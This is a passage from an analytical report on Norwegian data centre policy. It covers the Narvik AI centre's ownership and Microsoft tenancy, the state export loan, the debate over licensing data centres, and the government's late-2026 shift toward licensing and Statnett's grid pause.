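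Mímir Kristjánsson of the Red party says in Digi.no's *Flere partier krever konsesjonskrav for datasentre* (2026) that such data centres have nothing to do with sovereignty and only help large foreign technology companies set up in Norway, subsidised by Norwegian power. His claim about sovereignty is too strong, since Norwegian regulators have authority over data centres in Norway that they lack over those abroad. But he is right that a data centre's location does not show whom it serves. The July 2025 announcement offered Norwegian start-ups and researchers "priority access", without stating how much or at what price, and mentioned surplus capacity for users across the UK, the Nordic countries and northern Europe. It reserved no capacity for the Norwegian state. Tung's 2024 strategy had envisaged moving important services to Norwegian data centres in a crisis, which would require the state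 to have a right to use some of the machines.

Ownership has become less Norwegian since the announcement. Aker was to own half of the centre directly, but in March 2026 the partners folded the joint venture into Nscale, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder. Its share is about 20 percent, according to *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale* (Røise, 2026). Holm points out that Kjell Inge Røkke, who controls Aker, lives in Switzerland and that the other owners are global investors, often with roots in Silicon Valley. Røkke's address is a weak argument, because Aker has its headquarters in Norway and is listed on the Oslo exchange. The reduction in Aker's stake is a stronger one. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* reports that Nscale and the regional energy group Nordkraft have formed a company to manage the facilities. This gives Norwegians a part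 in running the site, but not control over what its tenant computes.

The Board of Technology's experts found that foreign companies own more than 90 percent of the data centre capacity in Norway, so Narvik is not unusual. Øivind A. Nilsen, an economist in the group, says in NHH's account that much of the return may therefore go to owners abroad. Some centres still have strategic value because they run critical services or give Norwegian companies, researchers and public bodies access to AI capacity. Nilsen wants Norway to ask which centres it should spend scarce resources on. By that standard, Norwegian use of the Narvik centre matters as much as its ownership.

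The centre does worst on control. Microsoft decides what to run on the GPUs it rents and whether to share them with OpenAI. When it took over the capacity in April, Norway had no licensing scheme that would have let the government set conditions. Oslo SV's *Stargate Norway* (2026), a motion from local branches of the Socialist Left to the Oslo party's annual meeting, argues that a data centre on Norwegian soil does not give Norway control of the technology, because foreign law can in some cases compel the companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Microsoft is exposed to such demands because it is an American company.

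A supplier can also have other priorities. The Red party's member of the Storting committee said that Norway had asked for more cloud capacity during the pandemic and did not get it, because Microsoft preferred more profitable business. The Green member cited a statement by Microsoft that it could not guarantee uninterrupted services regardless of the American president's policy. Both examples come from the opposition and neither concerns Narvik, but they describe the kind of crisis in which national control would matter.

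The Oslo motion calls for Norwegian or public co-ownership wherever a project uses common resources, and compares data centres with hydropower, fisheries and oil, which Norway brought under democratic control in the twentieth century. Co-ownership would keep more of the profit in the country but would do less to limit the reach of foreign law. Aker still owned half of the centre when Microsoft signed its first contract, but Microsoft was still subject to American law. If the aim is to secure services in a crisis, the terms of the contracts matter more than who owns the shares.

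Tung's letter gives an example of such terms, for a planned national cloud service. The government has chosen a model in which one or a few private suppliers own and run a closed cloud for the state. The suppliers must guarantee national control, and the government intends to protect the service under the Security Act. This supports her view that the state need not own everything. It also makes the Narvik centre look weak as a security measure, since the companies have announced no comparable guarantees for it.

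Narvik also fits poorly with her own definition of sovereignty. In the letter, she wrote that 75 percent of Norwegian public bodies use Microsoft as a supplier. She did not see that as a problem in itself, but called the concentration of critical infrastructure in a few companies a vulnerability. A month later, Microsoft took the remaining capacity in Narvik in place of a second American customer. More compute in Norway may well be useful, but this compute comes through a supplier the public sector already depends on heavily.

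Holm concludes that either the government does not know what is being built in Narvik or it has completely redefined national control. The second claim has some merit. Tung had said openly that sovereignty did not mean full national control, which is defensible but fits poorly with a speech that promised national security. Holm also worries about the speed of AI development. He cites a warning from Jack Clark, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, that the industry has an accelerator and no brakes, and sees Narvik as one of the accelerators. Norwegian ownership would not address this worry, since a state-owned centre could speed up AI just as much.

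### The state's export loan

By June 2026 the state's export credit agency, Eksfin, had lent the project 2.2 billion kroner. That is more than three times what the Research Council granted Sigma2 for public supercomputing from 2016 to 2024, though the loan has to be repaid. Eksfin was not under Tung's ministry. According to *Hvorfor får Røkkes KI-datasenter lån fra staten?* (Viseth, 2026), the government as a whole supported the loan afterwards.

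Lars Sørgard, an economics professor at the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), made the main case against Eksfin's support for the data centre. In his view, Eksfin should help only projects that would fall just short of being profitable without it. Both Eksfin and Nscale say the interest rate is the same as at private banks, and Sørgard asks what role a state lender then has. He also says the gains from helping a data centre may not stay in Norway, and he finds it rather pointless to spend public money to increase demand for power.

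Nscale replied in background conversations that it had not needed the loan, but that states and banks often finance large projects together. This answers the charge that the loan was a gift to Røkke, because a loan at the market rate contains little or no subsidy if the rate reflects the risk. But it makes Sørgard's question harder to answer, because if Nscale could have borrowed the money elsewhere, the state has taken on risk without bringing about anything new.

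Eksfin justified the loan by classing data centres as exporters of services, although neither its mandate nor its annual instructions mention data centres. The classification is reasonable if Microsoft sells the capacity to customers abroad. But Tung had argued that centres in Norway would let the country produce its own critical services. One centre can do both, but GPUs in use for customers abroad are not available to Norway at the same time. Her argument therefore becomes weaker as the centre exports more.

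Eksfin could have made the loan conditional on capacity for Norwegian users. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because it has cited confidentiality and redacted its correspondence records. Viseth notes that Innovation Norway, another state lender, had explained its loan to Morrow, a battery maker that went bankrupt weeks before the Nscale loan became known. State credit for a private data centre can support public computing. Eksfin has also guaranteed 727 million kroner for Lefdal Mine Datacenter, which houses Olivia, and the public use there is openly known.

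The risk has become more visible since the summer. *Spår børskrasj for KI-sentre som bygges på gigantgjeld* (Osgjerd and Strøm, 2026) reports that economists fear a bubble in data centre construction, including in Norway. Nscale lost 1.02 billion dollars in six months and had yet to secure financing for a 44.6-billion-dollar project for Anthropic, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). Microsoft has withdrawn from Nscale's first British centre and, according to *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026), turned down an option to more than double its contract in Texas.

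Narvik looks safer than those projects. It already has 230 MW of grid capacity, whereas the British centre cannot get power until the 2030s. Nscale also told the British press that its other contracts with Microsoft were unaffected. Røise reported in October that the company was preparing to list in New York at a value of around 350 billion kroner, about twice what several investors thought reasonable. If the listing succeeds, Aker and the other shareholders stand to gain from a rising share price, while Eksfin, which is lending at the same rate as the banks, can at best get its money back with interest.

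## Whether the state should license data centres

While Tung was minister, a company that wanted to build a data centre in Norway needed the municipality to approve a land-use plan and the grid company to connect the centre. It also had to register with the communications authority, Nkom. It did not need a state licence, and Tung argued from spring 2025 until her last summer in office that the state should not require one. Two months after she left, the government said it would introduce licensing.

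### The rules from Tung's term

The registration duty came into force on 1 January 2025, through a new Electronic Communications Act and a data centre regulation. These were the first Norwegian rules written specifically for the industry. They apply to anyone who sells data centre services and to anyone who runs a centre with more than 0.5 MW of subscribed power. In a letter of 24 March 2025 (Stortinget, *Dokument 8:112 S (2024–2025)*, 2025), Tung listed what operators must tell Nkom: where the centre is, what services it offers, how much power it subscribes to, how much of that goes to mining cryptocurrency, and which public bodies are customers. Operators must also assess risks, plan for emergencies, hold exercises and report incidents. Through registration, Nkom learns that a centre exists and who runs it, but Nkom does not decide whether anyone may build one.

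The Ministry of Energy's waste-heat rules require anyone planning a data centre above 2 MW to analyse the costs and benefits of using its heat, for example to warm homes. Nscale broke this requirement in Narvik. In late 2025 the ministry consulted on a stricter version, which would also require operators to use the heat whenever the analysis showed that the benefits exceeded the costs.

In her data centre strategy of summer 2025, Tung covered security and waste heat, and promised a temporary ban on new centres that mainly mine cryptocurrency such as bitcoin. The Storting had asked in June 2024 for a study of a ban, due that autumn, but the government missed the deadline. By December 2025 the government was preparing a planning provision under the Planning and Building Act.

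| Measure | Date | Legal status in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration duty and security rules | 1 January 2025; existing operators had until 1 July 2025 | In force |
| Waste-heat analysis for centres above 2 MW | 1 April 2025 | In force |
| Analysis from 1 MW, and a duty to use profitable heat | Consultation in late 2025 | Proposed change to the Energy Act |
| Data centre strategy | Summer 2025 | Government policy, not law |
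| Temporary ban on new cryptocurrency centres | Planned for early 2026 | In preparation |

In early 2026 the Storting asked for a proposal to ban new cryptocurrency centres. At the time, Nkom knew of eight centres that used between 30 and 100 percent of their power for mining, according to Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)* (2026), a report from the energy and environment committee. In June the Conservatives were still calling for a ban and wanted it to be permanent.

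### How Tung argued against a licence

Tung answered three proposals for licensing in three letters to the Storting, though other ministers wrote parts of them. The first letter is dated 3 April 2024 and attached to Stortinget's *Innst. 383 S (2023–2024)* (2024). In it, the energy minister, Terje Aasland, advised the Storting to reject licensing. Grid companies must by law connect everyone who asks, on neutral terms. Aasland warned that letting the authorities choose between customers would be a major change to the power market and might harm projects that Norway wanted. In her own part, Tung promised the registration duty and said that Norwegians had to accept that data centres use some of their power.

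In March 2025 she repeated Aasland's sentences about the power market almost word for word, now as her own. She added that licences bring bureaucracy and delay, and that a licence would "break radically" with a system in which municipalities decide whether and where to build. She also said the authorities needed to know more about the industry before considering new rules, and that registration would provide that knowledge.

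Tung made her fullest case against licensing in her letter of 16 December 2025 (Stortinget, *Dokument 8:60 S (2025–2026) om konsesjonssystem for etablering av datasentre*, 2025). She wrote that any shortage of power or grid capacity had to be solved through energy policy, not by shutting one group of users out of the market. She also warned that a licence meant to hold back new centres could conflict with the free movement of goods and services under the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement, which links Norway to the EU market. The government would then have to assess how much room the agreement left for such a licence.

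Two of Tung's objections concerned the criteria. The proposal would have required data centres to be of public benefit. Tung replied that the law does not define public benefit, that what counts as public benefit changes over time, and that officials would have to compare centres in advance in a fast-moving market. The proposal would also have required centres to be open about their customers, which she thought could make a centre a target for espionage or sabotage.

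In July 2026 Tung told the newspaper Klassekampen that licensing was not the right answer (Vangsnes, 2026, *Tung avviser datasenterkrav*). According to Digi.no, she again referred to energy policy, the EEA agreement and the rules already in force.

Her conclusion stayed the same over these years, but her reasons changed. In March 2025 her reason was that the authorities knew too little about the industry to consider licensing. In December she wrote that they knew much more than ever before, and she used the registration that had given them this knowledge as a reason why a licence was not needed. The legal objection to licensing was also new in December. In the earlier letters, EEA law had come up only in connection with a cryptocurrency ban and a tax on data storage. The objection may still be valid, but it can hardly have been the original reason for rejecting a licence.

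### What the other parties wanted

The Socialist Left proposed licensing data centres in 2024 and again in 2025. In the second proposal, *Representantforslag 60 S (2025–2026)*, Bergstø, Høyer-Berntsen and colleagues complain that nobody coordinates how many centres Norway gets or where they go. A company would apply for a licence from a national body, such as the energy regulator NVE, and would still need the municipality's approval. The party mainly wanted to decide what scarce power and land should be used for.

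The Red party agreed but wanted to go further. In March 2025 it proposed halting all new commercial data centres until new rules were in place, and requiring the Storting to consider every project of 25 MW or more. Aasland replied that companies would split their projects to stay below the limit, which seems likely. The Red party's main complaint is that Norway is wasting its power on foreign technology companies.

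The Greens gave more weight to security and democracy. They regard data centres as critical infrastructure and want them to have Norwegian or European owners. Local politicians often do not know who a centre's customers are, which the Greens called a democratic problem and a possible security risk.

The Conservatives changed their position the most. In May 2024 they saw no reason to treat data centres differently from other power-intensive industries. Two years later, in *Representantforslag 321 S (2025–2026)*, Bjørnsen, Farahmand and colleagues asked the government to study licensing for all large power users and report by the end of 2027. Press reports that the party had proposed a licensing requirement therefore overstated its position. The party's main concern was what Norway gets in return for its power. It suggested looking at auctions for grid access, modelled on those for salmon-farming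 permits, and at requiring new centres to finance new power production. It also raised the idea of reserving a share of each centre's compute for Norwegian or Nordic users, which the state had not secured in Narvik.

Labour, the Progress Party and the Liberals opposed licensing. The Liberals feared it would deter investors, since Sweden and Denmark had no similar requirement.

### How much power is at stake

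A 230 MW centre like the one in Narvik would use about 2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year at full load (230 MW × 8,760 hours). Centres do not run at full load all the time, and the regulator NVE's *Metode for framskriving av strømforbruk i datasentre* (2026) assumes they use 70 percent of their capacity, which gives 1.4 TWh. Norway's data centres used 3.3 TWh in total in 2025.

Nscale also wants a 1,000 MW site in Hemnes, further south in Nordland county. Its capacity would equal about 4 percent of Norway's record demand of roughly 25,000 MW. At 70 percent load, the site would use about 6 TWh a year, nearly twice as much as Norway's whole data centre industry used in 2025.

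Many planned centres will never open. By March 2026, new centres had reserved 3,500 MW of grid capacity and would use 21.5 TWh a year if companies built them all. NVE gives a project a 25 percent chance of being built if it only has a reservation, 50 percent if the company has decided to invest, and 75 percent once building has started. Allowing also for the years a centre needs to reach full operation, NVE estimates consumption of about 8 TWh in 2030. *A data centre industry for a greener future*, the energy chapter of Tung's strategy on Regjeringen.no, had cited 6 TWh for 2030 and an older NVE estimate that consumption could reach 8 TWh by 2040, ten years later than in the new estimate.

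### Do Tung's premises hold?

Tung was right that a shortage of power is a matter for energy policy. Norway still had a surplus, and more power plants and lines would ease the problem for every industry. The government tried this first. On 7 August 2026, Støre and Aasland presented measures meant to halve the time it takes to plan and build the grid, according to *Government presents package of measures to speed up power and grid expansion* (2026), a summary by the law firm BAHR.

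But new lines take years, and until they are ready someone has to allocate the existing capacity. Grid companies did so by "maturity", meaning how well a project could show that it would go ahead. Data centres did well under this rule, and in December 2025 they held 3,363 of the 8,004 MW that the grid operator Statnett had reserved for new consumption. The rule was neutral between industries, so grid companies could not use it to put a factory ahead of a data centre on the grounds that Norway needed the factory more. The state could set such priorities through licences, which NVE could issue. Tung's premise therefore bears more on which ministry should act than on whether the state should use licences.

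The existing rules were less complete than she suggested. Sævold (2026) reported in *Se kartet* in July that Norway had no complete official overview of its data centres, eighteen months after the registration duty took effect. Nkom had 88 centres on its register that January, so Tung could fairly say that the authorities knew more than before. But NVE still had to combine information from several sources, and did not know how much power companies used in data centres that served only their own needs. Even a complete register would not have settled the dispute, which was about centres not yet built.

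Tung had also written that Norway was ahead of other European countries in regulating data centres. This was out of date by August 2026, judging by Teknisk Ukeblad's comparison, *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge* (2026). In Ireland, where data centres use 23 percent of the metered electricity, large new centres must provide their own generation or storage to match what they draw from the grid. They must also arrange for new renewable production equal to at least 80 percent of their annual consumption. The Netherlands allows the very largest centres in only two areas. In June 2026 Danish politicians agreed to rank grid applications by purpose, with ordinary data centres in the lowest of four groups, so the Liberals' comparison with Denmark from four months earlier no longer held.

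These examples also weaken the legal objection, since all three countries are in the EU and must follow the same free-movement rules. They don't prove that a Norwegian licence would be lawful, because Ireland regulates grid connection, Denmark the queue for it and the Netherlands land use, and none of these is a licence that depends on public benefit. A better argument comes from Tung's own government, which told the Storting that measures milder than a ban on cryptocurrency mining would be easier to reconcile with the EEA agreement, then prepared a temporary ban on new mining centres. If it thought a ban might be lawful, it could hardly rule out a licence with clear conditions. The objection is a good reason to draft the law carefully, which is close to what Tung wrote in December.

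The argument about municipalities is the weakest. Naturvernforbundet (2026), a conservation organisation, pointed out that onshore wind farms and ground-mounted solar plants already need both a licence and a valid land-use plan, and the Socialist Left proposed the same for data centres. A municipality knows its land and residents, but it is badly placed to judge whether a region's spare power should go to a data centre or to a factory in the next municipality.

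Tung's best argument was that public benefit is hard to define. For example, she thought the Narvik centre would be useful because Norwegian and European customers could buy compute there, but almost any commercial centre could meet that standard. Tekna (2025), a union for graduates in science and technology, supported something like a licence if it was proportionate and based on risk. That could limit the problem, because the state would examine only the largest or most sensitive centres, but it would still need a standard for judging them.

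### The government changes course

On 9 November 2026, Aasland and Micaelsen, Tung's successor, announced that the government would introduce licensing. No licensing law exists yet, and *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026) says only that the government aims to introduce a scheme. The government plans to present the criteria in autumn 2027, according to *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre* (Tveitdal, 2026). It is also considering stricter rules for grid connection and making developers help pay for new power.

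On the same day Statnett announced a pause that will last until 1 August 2027 at the latest. Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026) lists what it covers:

- new reservations of grid capacity for data centres
- new applications for technical approval of a data centre's installations
- pending applications to connect directly to the 420-kilovolt grid, the highest voltage level

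Statnett says the pause is meant to keep the grid stable while it writes new technical requirements (Teige, 2026, *Norway’s Grid Hits Pause*). The pause does not stop all building, but it can affect companies that have already reserved capacity, because they may still need technical approval. Sævold (2026), in *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen*, found that only 6 of 24 reservations up to 1 August could proceed as normal. Lars Haltbrekken of the Socialist Left wanted to hold back all new centres until licensing is in place, according to Nejad (2026), in *Åpner for inngrep i eksisterende datasentre*.

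The government no longer assumes that more power and grid capacity will be enough. In *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (Norway's News in English, 2026), Aasland says it is no longer "desirable or possible" to supply every data centre that wants to come. Statnett's figures help explain why. Data centres in operation draw 800 MW, others have reserved 4,200 MW, and a further 9,100 MW is in the queue, about twice as much as in December 2025. Together, these amount to more than half of Norway's record demand.

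The government also gave up the view that registration and the existing rules were sufficient, and accepted that the state should have a say alongside the municipalities. It did not settle the legal objection, since a licence's compatibility with the EEA agreement depends on conditions that the government has not written. Micaelsen largely agreed with Tung on public benefit. He said that centres running health data or tax services are clearly useful and cryptocurrency centres are not, but that it is hard to draw the line between them.

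Aasland had advised the Storting against licensing in 2024 and now announced it, so the change of minister does not explain the shift by itself. The energy authorities had just warned of a power shortage within a few years if the growth continued. Labour also governs in a minority and had agreed the 2026 budget with four parties, three of which wanted licensing. Norway's News in English suggested the new measures might help the next budget pass.

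### The industry's response

Reynir Johannesson of the industry association Norsk Datasenterindustri warned in Digi.no's *Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner* (2026) that companies would build in other countries if the measures harmed them badly. Some probably will, though several of the obvious alternatives have tightened their own rules. The IT veteran Haakon Bryhni called eight months "an eternity in the AI industry", as quoted in Sævold's *Forvirret av datasenter-frysen?* (2026). The American firm Lyten, however, played down the pause, according to ABC Nyheter's *Lyten avdramatiserer datasenterpause* (2026).

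NHO, Norway's largest employers' organisation, proposed an alternative to licensing. Its director of industrial policy, Strandskog (2026), agreed in *Datasenterkøen kan ryddes allerede nå* that the queue was a serious problem, but thought maturity requirements and a queue fee could clear it within months, whereas a licensing scheme would take years. A fee would probably remove many speculative applications, because companies applying in several places at once would have to pay for each one. Tung had noted in December that some companies seemed to be doing this. But a fee would not distinguish useful centres from less useful ones, and the wealthiest technology companies would hardly notice it.

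In late November, Nicolaysen (2026) accepted licensing in *Konsesjonsordningen for datasentre må tegnes for hvert budområde* but argued that the state must assess each of Norway's five electricity price areas separately, because their power balance and emissions differ so much. The same data centre could then deserve a licence in one area but not in another.
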